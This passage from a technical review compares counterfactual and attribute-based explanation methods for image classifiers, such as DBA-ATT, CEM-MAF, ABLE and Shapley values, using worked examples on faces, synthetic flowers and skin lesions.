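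Sampling more widely causes a different problem, because features that matter across the dataset can hide those that matter locally. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this on two interlocking half-moons of data points. For tabular data, LIME samples from the range of the whole dataset and relies on the weights to make the fit local. At three points in different parts of the half-moons, it produced boundaries with similar slopes, although the classifier's boundary ran in different directions nearby.

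Laugel and colleagues proposed growing a sphere around the input until it reaches a point of the other class, then fitting the surrogate to samples around that point. On a credit dataset, this raised the surrogate's agreement with the classifier near the input from 0.67 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Narrowing LIME's weights raised it only to 0.70.

The choice can even reverse an explanation. Vlassopoulos and colleagues compared LIME with DBA-TAB, the version of their method for tables, on a classifier of heart disease. For one patient, a feature counting major blood vessels pushed strongly towards heart disease according to DBA-TAB and strongly away from it according to LIME. Both could be right, because DBA-TAB describes the nearest boundary and LIME describes the probabilities around the patient. Only DBA-TAB's explanation helps to say what would change the diagnosis, and its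 direction did reach the boundary sooner. This patient was an extreme case. Over the whole dataset, the average distance to the boundary was 1.18 for DBA-TAB and 1.30 for LIME.

### DBA-ATT step by step

DBA-ATT encodes the input as a latent vector *z*<sub>0</sub> and finds the *k* training images of the opposite class that are nearest to it in the latent space. It then uses bisection to search the straight line from *z*<sub>0</sub> to each image's latent vector for the point where the classifier's label changes. The decoder turns the midpoint of the line into an image, and the classifier labels it. If the midpoint has the same class as the input, the change lies in the far half of the line, and otherwise in the near half. Ten halvings locate the change to within a thousandth of the line's length. The method keeps the boundary point closest to *z*<sub>0</sub>, denoted *z<sub>b</sub>*.

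Suppose the latent space has two coordinates, the input is at (0, 0), and the class switches where the first coordinate reaches 1. The line to a neighbour at (2, 1) crosses the boundary at (1, 0.5), a distance of 1.12. The line to another neighbour at (4, 0.4) crosses it at (1, 0.1), a distance of 1.005, so the method keeps this point. The closest boundary point is (1, 0), but no neighbour lies in that direction. The method is therefore inexact, but the number of searches doesn't grow with the number of latent coordinates, and the search stays between real examples.

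Next, the method needs samples on both sides of the boundary. Filling a sphere, as Laugel and colleagues do, would take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. DBA-ATT instead places two anchors for each attribute *j*, at *z<sub>b</sub>* + *αθ<sub>j</sub>* and *z<sub>b</sub>* − *αθ<sub>j</sub>*, where *θ<sub>j</sub>* is the annotator's direction. The step size *α* is *r* times the distance from *z*<sub>0</sub> to *z<sub>b</sub>*. Each sample is an average of all the anchors, with random positive weights that sum to 1, which simplifies to

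*z* = *z<sub>b</sub>* + *α* Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*w<sub>j</sub>*<sup>+</sup> − *w<sub>j</sub>*<sup>−</sup>)*θ<sub>j</sub>*.

With two attributes, the weights might be 0.5 for more smile, 0.1 for less smile, and 0.2 each for more and less blur. The sample then moves by 0.4*α* along the smile direction and not at all along the blur direction. The two weights for an attribute often nearly cancel, so many samples change noticeably in only a few attributes.

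The decoder turns every sample into an image, which the classifier labels. The annotators convert the same sample into attribute scores, which the method rescales to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A logistic regression then predicts the labels from the scores, and its coefficients *β<sub>j</sub>* are the explanation. If the coefficient is 2 for "Smile" and 0.5 for "Blurry", a typical change in the smile score affects the regression's prediction four times as much as a typical change in the blur score.

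The coefficients also give a direction in latent space,

*δ* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *β<sub>j</sub>θ<sub>j</sub>*.

DBA-ATT uses it to choose *r*, trying 28 values from 0.1 to 10 and keeping the one whose direction reaches the boundary in the shortest distance from the input.

### Label stability

Every label in this procedure comes from a decoded image. If the classifier recognises a smiling woman in a photograph but not in its reconstruction, the search starts on the wrong side of the boundary and may find no change of label between the reconstruction and its neighbours of the "other" class. DBA-ATT therefore requires label stability, which means that the classifier assigns the same class to the photograph and its reconstruction.

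On a set of artificial flower images, label stability rose from 74% to 90% when Vlassopoulos and colleagues kept the checkpoint that best preserved the classifier's probabilities. After each pass through the training data, they measured the average change in the probability,

(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*c*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) − *c*(*x<sub>i</sub>*′)|,

where *c* is the probability and *x<sub>i</sub>*′ the reconstruction of *x<sub>i</sub>*.

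The reconstruction must keep the original photograph's label, but that alone is not enough. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the label stays the same, but the reconstruction may be much closer to the boundary than the photograph. DBA-ATT would then describe too small a change. Leaving out images whose labels change when reconstructed also biases the evaluation, since a slight loss of detail most easily flips the label of an image near the boundary. These borderline cases are often the ones people want explained.

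### Flowers with a known rule

For a real classifier, nobody knows the correct explanation. Vlassopoulos and colleagues therefore wrote a program that draws flowers from five numbers: petal length (PL), petal width (PW), sepal length (SL), sepal width (SW) and colour (C). A flower belongs to class A if

0.33(PL + PW + C) < 0.5 and 0.33(PL + PW + SL) > 0.4,

and otherwise to class B. A network trained on 4,000 of these images classified 98.75% of 2,000 new ones correctly, so its boundary must closely follow the two planes in the rule. The annotators learned from yes-or-no labels that marked whether each number was above the middle of its range.

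The researchers explained 50 test images and compared the coefficients with those of the true planes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Besides LIME-ATT, they tested CEM-MAF, which searches for a similar image in the other class, and a single linear model fitted to the whole dataset with direct access to the five numbers.

| Method | Cosine with better-matching plane | Cosine with nearest plane | Latent distance to boundary |
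|---|---|---|---|
| DBA-ATT | 0.925 | 0.858 | 0.6 |
| LIME-ATT | 0.719 | 0.570 | 1.0 |
| CEM-MAF | 0.640 | 0.458 | 1.0 |
| One linear model | 0.454 | 0.403 | 1.8 |

A cosine of 0.925 corresponds to an angle of 22 degrees, 0.719 to 44 degrees and 0.640 to 50 degrees. The better-matching plane is a lenient standard, because the evaluator picks whichever plane suits the explanation. But there is a good reason to use it, since a flower in class B can break both conditions, and crossing only the nearest plane would then leave it in class B. DBA-ATT does best by either standard.

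Petal length helps explain the gap. A flower can fall outside class A because its petals are too long, which breaks the first condition, or too short, which breaks the second. A surrogate that averages over both parts of the boundary can assign petal length no importance. This is why all the other methods missed petal length in the image where DBA-ATT had its largest advantage.

The researchers also tested the methods directly on the five numbers, without images. DBA-TAB then scored 0.998 on the better-matching plane, and LIME scored 0.773. So most of LIME's error came from how it samples and fits, and relatively little from the VAE or the annotators.

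The cosines are better evidence than the distances in the last column. DBA-ATT chooses *r* to minimise the distance to the boundary, so comparing the methods on that distance favours it. The flowers are also an easy case for attributes, because the five numbers vary independently, the user has labels for all of them, and nothing else affects the class.

### Faces

Vlassopoulos and colleagues also compared the methods on the CelebA classifier of smiling women. Over 30 photographs, the average latent distance to the boundary was 2.0 for DBA-ATT, 2.1 for LIME-ATT and 2.7 for CEM-MAF. They give no margins of error, and DBA-ATT had an advantage because its *r* was again tuned on this measure, so the difference between DBA-ATT and LIME-ATT means little.

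LIME-ATT also found that open mouths and blur influenced the classifier. The study's best-known result, the sensitivity to blur, therefore came from the user's list of attributes and did not require sampling at the boundary. CEM-MAF got the influence of "Male" wrong.

Vlassopoulos and colleagues suggest that LIME-ATT did much better here than with the flowers because the classifier's probability changes most quickly in roughly the direction of the boundary, so following the steepest change leads to the boundary. The class definition probably helps too. Petal length can push a flower either way, but more smile always favours "smiling woman" and "Male" always counts against it, so averaging over different parts of the boundary doesn't cancel either attribute's effect.

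LIME-ATT was also hardly local on CelebA. It used LIME's default width, which is 7.5 for a latent space with 100 coordinates. If the latent vectors follow a standard Gaussian distribution, most samples lie about 14 units from a typical input, and their weights differ little. A sample whose squared distance is one standard deviation below average gets only about 2.4 times the weight of one that is one standard deviation above. So the experiment doesn't show how LIME-ATT would have performed with a narrower width.

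A test that avoids the VAE would make the blur result more convincing. A developer could blur ordinary photographs by increasing amounts, run the classifier on them, and see whether its decisions change.

### High fidelity with a missing attribute

On CelebA, DBA-ATT's surrogate reproduced 97.3% of the classifier's yes-or-no labels. LIME-ATT's surrogate had a fidelity of 32.7%, but this is the share of variation in the classifier's probabilities that it explains, so the two numbers are not comparable. Vlassopoulos and colleagues say that no single measure suits both methods, because each surrogate fits samples from a different region.

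DBA-ATT's samples also differ from one another only along the chosen attribute directions. Suppose a classifier switches class where

*z*<sub>1</sub> + 3*z*<sub>2</sub> = 3,

and the user has an attribute for *z*<sub>1</sub> but none for *z*<sub>2</sub>. All the samples then lie on a line through the boundary point, along which only *z*<sub>1</sub> changes. The label switches once on this line, so a surrogate with a single attribute can reproduce every label. Its fidelity is 100%, even though the classifier depends three times as strongly on *z*<sub>2</sub>, which belongs to the residual.

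If the route to the boundary along *δ* is much longer than the distance to *z<sub>b</sub>*, the list probably lacks an attribute that matters. From (0, 0), for example, the boundary is 3 units away along the attribute direction but only 0.95 units away by the shortest route. Another check would be to add random movements along the residual to the samples and measure how far the fidelity falls.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) argues that a test of fidelity should use a simple surrogate that includes the importance weights shown to the user. DBA-ATT meets this standard because its surrogate's coefficients are the explanation. The example shows that such a test can still miss an important attribute if the samples never vary it.

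High fidelity shows that the boundary is nearly straight along the chosen attributes. It doesn't show that the list is complete.

### Later ways to find the boundary

The closest later method to DBA-ATT is in Habaragamuwa, Oishi and Tanaka's *Achieving Explainability for Plant Disease Classification with Disentangled Variational Autoencoders* (2021), which also finds the nearest latent vectors of another class and approximates the boundary with a linear model. Their classifier works directly on the VAE's latent vector, so it doesn't have to classify a reconstruction. But the features are latent coordinates that the VAE has learned to separate, so a person has to look at generated leaves to work out whether a feature means yellowing or wrinkling.

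*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) locates the boundary with adversarial attacks, which search for the smallest change that makes a classifier switch class. It starts from 150 points close to the input. One attack pushes each point across the boundary, and a second pushes it back, giving a pair of points with one on each side. *ABLE* then fits a logistic regression to these pairs as the surrogate.

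Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on 18 neural networks trained on tables of data, such as credit records. The best version explained an average of 90.6% of the variation in the networks' probabilities, compared with 50.2% for LIME. As with DBA-ATT, the comparison is uneven, because each method was scored on points drawn by its own sampling procedure, and LIME had to fit a wider region than ABLE, whose points all lay close to the input. They also compared ABLE with three methods derived from LIME, but not with DBA.

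An adversarial attack applied directly to a photograph usually finds noise that nobody can see. Adding the noise moves the photograph across the boundary, but the user learns nothing about smiling from it. DBA-ATT lowers this risk by searching between the latent vectors of real images. An attack on a latent vector might also work, though *ABLE* doesn't test it.

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) goes back to sampling around the input. It samples more densely than LIME and fits a surrogate made of several linear pieces, which can follow a bend in the boundary. This helps only if the samples reach the boundary, and more pieces make the explanation harder to read.

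### Crossing the boundary without a decoder

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, avoid reconstructions by working in the classifier's own latent space. They start from a misclassified image and look for amounts *w* of each concept that would correct the classifier's answer, by minimising

loss(*y*, *t*(*z* + *wC*)) + 0.1|*w*|<sub>1</sub> + 0.01|*w*|<sub>2</sub>.

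The rows of *C* are the concept directions, *t* is the rest of the classifier, and *y* is the correct class. The two penalties keep the changes small and few. Limits on *w* stop the method from adding a concept that is already present or adding more of a concept than the examples contained. The resulting *w* lists how much to change each concept, so no surrogate is needed.

Each concept needed only about 100 images that showed it and 100 that didn't. The library had 170 concepts, including blurriness, and the researchers dropped two whose annotators were less than 70% accurate. To test the method, they trained animal classifiers with planted flaws, for example by showing dogs only in snow. They report that the method identified the flaw from a single misclassified photograph.

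This approach has no problem with label stability, but the user needs access to the classifier's internals and can't look at a decoded image to check what "adding snow" changed. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) objects that the results depend on the predefined concept list and can spread changes over irrelevant concepts.

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, also prefer the classifier's own latent space, arguing that a separate encoder and generator neglect the boundaries the classifier has learned. Their method reflects the latent vector across the decision boundary and learns a map from the latent space back to images. The user sees the image change gradually but gets no weights for named attributes.

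Shorter lists of changes are easier to read. *FlowCF* (2026) tests several methods on high-quality CelebA faces described by six latent features. It illustrates two examples, one with "Male" as the target and one with "Young". In both, its own method changes the decision by altering only the correct feature. DBA-ATT instead gives all nine attributes a coefficient, and the user has to judge which coefficients are large enough to matter.

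Methods also differ in how they treat rare combinations of attributes. A diffusion-based method in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) leaves a woman's face largely unchanged when used to add a beard, because CelebA has almost no bearded women. DBA-ATT is not limited in this way when it samples along attribute directions, so it can test how a classifier responds to a bearded woman, but the decoder may render her face poorly. *LeapFactual* notes that images just past the boundary are often not typical of their new class. A coefficient from DBA-ATT describes how the classifier separates these ambiguous faces, and may not hold for a clear case such as a broad grin.

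### When two boundaries are equally close

Similar inputs can be closest to very different parts of the decision boundary. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) gives the example of an automated check that accepts a profile picture only if the person's brightness differs enough from the background's. If the person is slightly lighter than the background, the easiest way to pass is to lighten them further. If they are slightly darker, it is to darken them further, so two almost identical pictures get opposite advice.

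If users can make only small changes, no method avoids this jump. Advice that varied smoothly from "darken" to "lighten" would have to pass through "change nothing", which doesn't help the person whose brightness matches the background. Fokkema and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, there are always classifiers for which no explanation can both vary smoothly with the input and point every user towards a better decision within reach. Linear classifiers don't have this problem, because their boundary lies in the same direction from every input.

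An unstable explanation from DBA-ATT is therefore not necessarily a fault. Stability tests can also miss the jump. Khadka and colleagues add slight noise to an input and count how many of the five most important features stay the same. This count doesn't show whether a feature's influence has changed sign. In the profile picture example, brightness would remain the most important feature even though the advice had reversed.

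One solution that Fokkema and colleagues discuss is to give the user several explanations. DBA-ATT already computes up to *k* boundary points and discards all but the nearest, so it could fit a second surrogate at another point almost as close. A user could then learn that either less of a smile or a more masculine face would change the decision.

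## Finding which attributes would have to be added to change the decision

DBA-ATT gives every attribute on the user's list a weight. A shorter explanation would name only what a face lacks. For example, the classifier calls a man unsmiling because he doesn't have high cheekbones, and would call him smiling if he did. CEM-MAF, which matched the known rule less well than DBA-ATT in the flower test, produces such explanations. Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations*, give each explanation two parts. The pertinent positive is a small part of the image that is enough on its own for the classifier to give the same class. The pertinent negative is a small addition that would change the class, so it must be absent for the decision to stand. The "MAF" in the method's name comes from the paper's original title, *Generating Contrastive Explanations with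 Monotonic Attribute Functions*.

### What it means to add something to a photograph

CEM, an earlier method from 2018, worked on greyscale images such as handwritten digits. A black pixel has the value zero and contains no ink, so raising its value adds ink. For instance, adding a short horizontal line at the top right of a 3 can make it look like a 5.

Colour photographs have no such empty value. If a person with dark hair stands in front of a white wall, raising the pixel values of the hair counts as an addition under CEM's definition, but it makes the hair disappear into the wall. Even in greyscale images, brighter pixels may not form anything a person can name. On pictures of clothing, CEM usually changed the class by altering a few pixels that people would hardly notice, and for one pair of trousers it found no reasonable change. CEM-MAF turned the trousers into a coat by adding sleeves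 and fabric between the legs.

Luss and colleagues define addition using attribute functions. Each function *g<sub>i</sub>* takes an image and returns a higher score the more clearly attribute *i* is present. It works like an annotator, except that its input is the decoded image instead of the latent vector. An edit counts as an addition if it raises at least one score and lowers none, which is why the functions are called monotonic. Putting make-up on a face is an addition, but turning brown hair black is not, because it lowers the "Brown Hair" score.

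Whether a change counts as an addition depends on the wording of the labels. CelebA has an attribute called "No Beard", so if the user's list includes it, shaving off a beard counts as adding an attribute. A user who wants to know whether removing glasses would change a decision has to put "No Glasses" on the list.

### The objective term by term

CEM-MAF searches the latent space of a GAN or VAE for a vector *z*′ whose decoded image *x*′ minimises

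*γ* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max(*g<sub>i</sub>*(*x*<sub>0</sub>) − *g<sub>i</sub>*(*x*′), 0) + *β* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*g<sub>i</sub>*(*x*′)| − *c* · min(*f*<sub>other</sub>(*x*′) − *f*<sub>orig</sub>(*x*′), *κ*) + *η*‖*x*<sub>0</sub> − *x*′‖² + *ν*‖*z*<sub>0</sub> − *z*′‖².

Here *x*<sub>0</sub> is the original image and *z*<sub>0</sub> is its latent vector. *f*<sub>orig</sub> is the classifier's score for the original class, and *f*<sub>other</sub> is its highest score for any other class.

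- The *γ* term penalises every attribute that becomes weaker, so that the edit loses nothing.
- The *β* term penalises the total of the attribute scores, so that the edit adds few attributes.
- The *c* term rewards a change of class. The reward stops growing once the new class leads by *κ*, which was 0.02 for CelebA.
- The last two terms keep the new image close to the original in its pixels and in latent space.

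Suppose a face scores 0.2 for "High Cheekbones" and 0.8 for "Bangs", and a candidate image scores 0.9 and 0.7. Only the "Bangs" score falls, by 0.1, so the *γ* term is 0.1*γ*. The *β* term rises from 1.0*β* to 1.6*β*.

The *β* term also rewards removing attributes the face already has. Reducing the bangs from 0.8 to 0 adds 0.8*γ* to the objective and subtracts 0.8*β*. Luss and colleagues set both *γ* and *β* to 100 for CelebA, so the two amounts cancel. In one of their examples, a woman becomes a man by gaining a single hair colour and losing her bangs, although the method is supposed only to add attributes. They explain that penalties discourage violations without ruling them out, but with these settings the penalties don't discourage removal. Making *γ* larger than *β* would restore the intended penalty on removal.

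The search runs for nine rounds of 1,000 steps. After each round, it multiplies *c* by ten if the class hasn't changed and halves it if it has. From the candidates that change the class, it keeps the one closest to the original in latent space, which may not be the one that adds the fewest attributes. The search requires the classifier's gradients, whereas DBA-ATT needs only the classifier's predictions. Vlassopoulos and colleagues found the settings difficult and resource-intensive to tune. Luss and colleagues reply that a user tunes them only once per classifier, though the search for *c* still takes 9,000 steps for every image.

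### Eight classes of face

For the CelebA experiment, Luss and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to sort faces into eight classes, one for each combination of young or old, male or female, and smiling or not. They explained its decisions with eleven attributes: high cheekbones, narrow eyes, an oval face, bags under the eyes, heavy make-up, lipstick, bangs, and grey, brown, black or blond hair. They left out "Young", "Male" and "Smiling" because these attributes define the classes, so explanations that used them would be useless.

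AIX360, IBM's collection of explanation methods, includes a worked example with one more attribute, "Pointy Nose". The classifier classifies the original picture as an old man who isn't smiling. CEM-MAF returns a picture that the classifier labels as an old man smiling, with the explanation "Added High_Cheekbones". The score for the original class falls from 4.7 to −0.6, and the score for the new class rises from −3.1 to 7.8. This is well beyond the decision boundary, partly because the example sets *κ* to 5, and a smaller change would probably have been enough to change the classification.

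A change in "High Cheekbones" may also be a smile, because smiling lifts the cheeks and a function trained on CelebA's labels for that attribute can learn to detect smiles. In a similar example in the paper, the edit also widened the man's mouth into a closed-mouth smile. Leaving "Smiling" off the list therefore doesn't guarantee a more informative explanation, because the same change can appear under the most closely related attribute still on the list.

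In another example, the explanation for why the classifier considers a woman young is that she lacks an oval face. In the 2020 version of the paper, Luss and colleagues report that their function for "Oval Face" was right for only 63.7% of 1,000 test images, compared with 84.5% for "High Cheekbones" and 93.0% for "Bangs". Editing the picture may well change the predicted age, but it is doubtful that "oval face" accurately describes the edit.

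### Comparing the parts that are enough

The comparison with LIME and Grad-CAM covers only pertinent positives, since neither method identifies attributes to add. Luss and colleagues cut each photograph into 200 patches and gave the classifier only the patches selected by the method being tested.

| Method on CelebA | Patches selected | Same class as full image | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM-MAF | 11.1 | 100% | −0.57 |
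| LIME | 66.0 | 56.8% | −0.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 32.0 | 32.6% | 0.11 |

The last column measures whether the classifier's confidence rises as patches are added back in order of importance, with −1 the best possible value. CEM-MAF scores 100% by design, because it keeps adding patches until the classifier predicts the original class. LIME and Grad-CAM aren't designed to find a sufficient set. On skin lesions, their patches preserved the original class in 98.9% and 97.4% of cases, though they used three and seven times as many patches as CEM-MAF.

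A small pertinent positive can also reflect the class the classifier predicts from almost no evidence. In the 2020 version, a single patch was enough to produce the prediction "nevus", an ordinary mole, which Luss and colleagues attribute to a heavy bias towards that class in the data. They suggest using tiny pertinent positives as a warning that a classifier may not be working in a meaningful way.

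### What 200 people preferred

Luss and colleagues also asked 200 people who worked in information technology to rate explanations of CelebA decisions. In each of 24 trials, a participant saw a photograph, the classifier's decision and one explanation, and answered "Is the explanation useful?" on a five-point scale. A second explanation from another method then appeared, and the participant rated how much it added to their understanding. Half the participants compared CEM-MAF with LIME and Grad-CAM. The other half saw pertinent positives and pertinent negatives as separate explanations.

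CEM-MAF received slightly higher ratings than the other methods on both questions. Its lead over Grad-CAM was small but unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0018 for usefulness and 0.0006 for added understanding). Most of this lead came from the pertinent negatives, while the pertinent positives received about the same ratings as Grad-CAM.

A pertinent negative describes in words what to add, whereas the other explanations highlight parts of a picture. The participants may therefore have preferred words to pictures, even without a contrast. Testing a list without any contrast, such as "smile, no make-up", would have separated the effect of using words from the effect of describing a contrast. LIME was also at a disadvantage because the researchers limited it to as many patches as CEM-MAF's pertinent positives used.

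The ratings measure how well people felt they understood the classifier. Luss and colleagues decided against asking participants to predict its decisions, because such a test would favour methods that show more of the image. The study therefore did not test whether the explanations improved anyone's actual understanding.

### Skin lesions without attribute labels

Each skin-lesion photograph was labelled with one of seven diagnoses but had no attribute labels. Luss and colleagues trained a VAE with 32 latent coordinates and an extra penalty on correlations between them. They moved each coordinate from −3 to 3, looked at how the decoded lesion changed, and chose ten coordinates that seemed to control size, roundness, darkness or the sharpness of the border. Each attribute function is the chosen coordinate itself, or its negative if the named property increases as the coordinate decreases.

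In one example, the classifier classifies a lesion as a melanoma but would classify it as a nevus if it were rounder. This fits medical descriptions, because melanomas tend to grow unevenly. In another, it would classify a harmless keratosis as a melanoma if the lesion were darker.

"Addition" means less for lesions than for faces, because a lesion always has some size and shade, while a face can have no make-up. The published explanations include both "rounder" and "more oval", and both "darker" and "lighter", so the rule that attributes may only increase hardly restricts the answer. The *β* term also works differently for a coordinate that can be negative. It penalises distance from zero in either direction, which pulls the lesion towards the average rather than towards having less of the attribute.

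The search can also change the 22 unnamed coordinates. To check an explanation, a user could start from the original latent vector, change only the coordinates for "rounder", and see whether the diagnosis still changes.

### Scoring attributes as necessary or sufficient

CEM-MAF explains one image at a time. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, instead measure how often changing an attribute would reverse a classifier's decisions across many images. They define two scores for an attribute *A* and a favourable outcome *y*:

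- necessity = P(the outcome would not be *y* if *A* were absent | *A* is present and the outcome is *y*)
- sufficiency = P(the outcome would be *y* if *A* were present | *A* is absent and the outcome is not *y*)

Suppose a classifier labels 50 faces with heavy make-up as attractive, and 20 of them lose that label when the make-up is removed. The necessity of heavy make-up is then 0.4. If the classifier labels 40 faces without heavy make-up as unattractive, and adding it changes the label of 30 of them to attractive, the sufficiency of heavy make-up is 0.75. An attribute can score high on one measure and low on the other. For example, heavy make-up would be sufficient but not necessary if the classifier also labelled many faces as attractive because they looked young.

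To produce the altered faces, Alipour and colleagues train a network called a shift predictor. It takes a latent vector of StyleGAN2, a face generator, and a request to increase, decrease or ignore each attribute, and returns a new latent vector. Its training loss penalises distance from the original vector and any mismatch between the requested attributes and those that an attribute classifier detects in the new image. The mismatch doesn't include attributes outside the request, so they can change too.

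Alipour and colleagues use 200 generated faces to explain an attractiveness classifier in terms of six CelebA attributes: blond hair, heavy make-up, baldness, moustache, youth and maleness. For simplicity, they treat each face's existing appearance as the starting value for each attribute and compute separate scores for increasing and decreasing it. More make-up and more youth were most likely to change the classification from "unattractive" to "attractive", while more baldness and a moustache were most likely to do the reverse.

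They first tried the method on a logistic regression that judged attractiveness from attribute scores alone, so they knew its weights. The attributes with negative weights (maleness, moustache and baldness) had high necessity scores when increased, and youth and heavy make-up, which had large positive weights, had the highest sufficiency scores. The scores therefore matched the direction of each attribute's influence. The comparison is only qualitative, and all six attributes affected the decision, so it doesn't show whether an irrelevant attribute would score zero.

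### Testing independence with beards and gender

Alipour and colleagues assume that the six attributes are independent. They need this assumption because their shift predictor learns what faces with a given attribute look like, whereas necessity and sufficiency concern what would happen if only that attribute changed. The two are the same if the attributes are independent.

Facial hair and gender are correlated. Suppose half the faces are men's, and 10% of the men but only 0.1% of the women have moustaches. About 99% of the faces with moustaches are men's. A network that has learned what such faces look like will tend to make a woman look male when it adds a moustache. The penalty on distance discourages unnecessary changes, but no term in the loss specifically preserves gender. Moving towards "more beard" had the same side effect in the experiment of Esser and colleagues.

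Suppose the classifier calls every woman attractive and no man. If adding a moustache also turns the women into men, they all lose the label, and the absence of a moustache appears perfectly necessary even though the classifier ignores facial hair. The published scores for moustaches and baldness could therefore partly reflect gender. Alipour and colleagues present the side effects in their pictures as a sign of realism, but acknowledge in their conclusion that failing to separate the attributes' effects is a drawback.

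Better editing would not settle how much an attribute affects the decision, because the answer also depends on whether other attributes change with it. For example, suppose a classifier rejects everyone with a beard and ignores gender, and 30% of men have beards. If the clean-shaven women it accepts were men and all their other attributes stayed fixed, it would still accept them all, so the effect of gender would be zero. If beards were allowed to follow gender, it would reject 30% of them. The right number depends on the auditor's question, as with the choice between original and projected directions, but only the first can be calculated if the attributes are assumed to be independent.

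*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) calculates sufficiency with a causal model that specifies which attributes influence which others. If the model has an arrow from gender to beard, changing gender can change the beard, but adding a beard does not change gender. The paper applies the framework to classifiers trained on CelebA.

The diagram alone may not determine a single score. Suppose 10% of young people and 30% of old people wear glasses, and we want to know what share of the young people without glasses would wear them if they were old. If everyone who wears glasses when young would also wear them when old, the share is 20/90, or 22%. If none of them would, it is 30/90, or 33%. Photographs of different people can't distinguish these cases. Bjøru and colleagues therefore calculate a range when the causal model is only partly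 known. They also assume that no outside factor influences two attributes at once. This assumption is questionable for celebrity portraits, because a single photo shoot can determine the make-up, the hair and the smile.

### Diffusion models and more realistic edits

Most recent work on CelebA makes its altered images with diffusion models. The usual method adds some noise to the photograph, then removes it while steering the result towards the other class. This tends to give sharper images than a VAE and doesn't require training a GAN. But the classifier has to guide the process while the picture is still noisy, which makes ordinary classifiers unreliable. DiME (2022) avoids this problem by estimating a clean image at every step, which takes about 1,800 steps per explanation.

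*Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* collects results for these methods on adding or removing a smile in CelebA. Nine of the ten method versions with reported results reversed at least 97% of decisions. The paper's own method reversed all of them, but its images were less realistic by the standard measure than those of every other method in the comparison. It changed smiles mainly by exaggerating or flattening the cheekbones, much as CEM-MAF did.

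Even with a realistic picture, the user still has to work out what changed. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) uses a separate network to score all 40 CelebA attributes, which gives each change a name. In one of its tests, a tag resembling a copyright mark appears in the corner of the photographs and correlates with smiling. None of the 40 attributes describes such a tag, but a user could see it appear or disappear in the picture, which is a good reason to show the image alongside the list of attributes.

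C-VCE, the method in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, builds the attributes into the diffusion model. A layer in the middle of the network predicts them, and the user can switch them on or off while the network removes noise, so C-VCE doesn't need a separate classifier that tolerates noise. According to the paper, C-VCE changes decisions at least as often as earlier methods on benchmarks such as CelebA, and its edited images stay closer to the original photographs. However, the built-in layer guides the edits, so an auditor of an existing classifier has to run that classifier on the finished images to check whether its decisions also change.

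C-VCE's edits are also meant to preserve correlations between attributes, so the method may fail to produce rare combinations such as a bearded woman. An auditor could easily mistake such a failure for evidence that the classifier ignores beards. A separate beard detector could show whether the edit added a beard.

Other methods limit where the image can be edited. *MaskDiME* (2026) selects the top 5% of the image for smiles and 10% for age, which helps keep the person recognisable. But masks, like heat maps, are poorly suited to blur or lighting.

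Vo-Hoang, Do and Le (2026), in *Human explanation for counterfactual process*, use masks for parts of the face and cover all 40 attributes. Their method reversed 98% of decisions on high-quality CelebA images, and a face recognition check matched every edited face to the original person. It takes about a minute per image on a modest graphics processor. However, the method includes an adversarial step, which uses the classifier's gradients to push the image towards the other class. Such a step can change a decision without visibly changing the attribute, so the 98% may overstate how often the named edit was responsible. Counting the reversals before that step would show how many came from the attribute edit alone.

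## Dividing a prediction among the chosen attributes

CEM-MAF identifies attributes a face lacks, and the necessity and sufficiency scores of Alipour and colleagues estimate how often changing one attribute would reverse a decision. A user may instead want to know how much each attribute contributed to one score. Suppose a classifier of smiling women gives a photograph a probability of 1.0, while its average over all photographs is 0.3. The explanation should divide the difference of 0.7 between "Smile" and "Male". The usual method is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members.

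### The Shapley value for two attributes

The calculation starts from a value function, *v*(*S*), which gives the classifier's expected score when only the attributes in the set *S* are known. Suppose the classifier makes no mistakes, 50% of the people in the photographs smile, 60% are women, and the two attributes are independent. For a photograph of a smiling woman, the expected scores are:

| Known about the face | Expected score |
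|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 |
| The person smiles | 0.6 |
| The person is a woman | 0.5 |
| Both | 1.0 |

Learning about the smile first raises the expected score from 0.3 to 0.6, a gain of 0.3. Learning about it after the gender raises the score from 0.5 to 1.0, a gain of 0.5. The Shapley value of "Smile" is the average of these two gains, 0.4. The gains for gender are 0.2 and 0.4, so its value is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.7, the total rise in the score from 0.3 to 1.0.

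For *n* attributes, the Shapley value of attribute *i* is

*φ<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that don't contain *i*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the attributes in *S* come before *i*. With two attributes, it is always one half.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all four of the following properties. The values add up to the whole difference. An attribute that never changes the expected score gets zero. Two attributes that have the same effect in every combination get equal values. If two scores are added together, each attribute's value for the total is the sum of its values for the two scores.

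A Shapley value differs from a surrogate's weight. If the classifier's score is a weighted sum of independent attribute scores, the Shapley value of attribute *j* is

*φ<sub>j</sub>* = *β<sub>j</sub>*(*a<sub>j</sub>* − average of *a<sub>j</sub>*).

An attribute with a large weight gets a Shapley value near zero for a face with an average amount of it, because the Shapley value measures how much the attribute moved this face's score away from the average score. The weight measures how much the score would change if the attribute changed.

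### Why a dozen attributes are manageable and pixels are not

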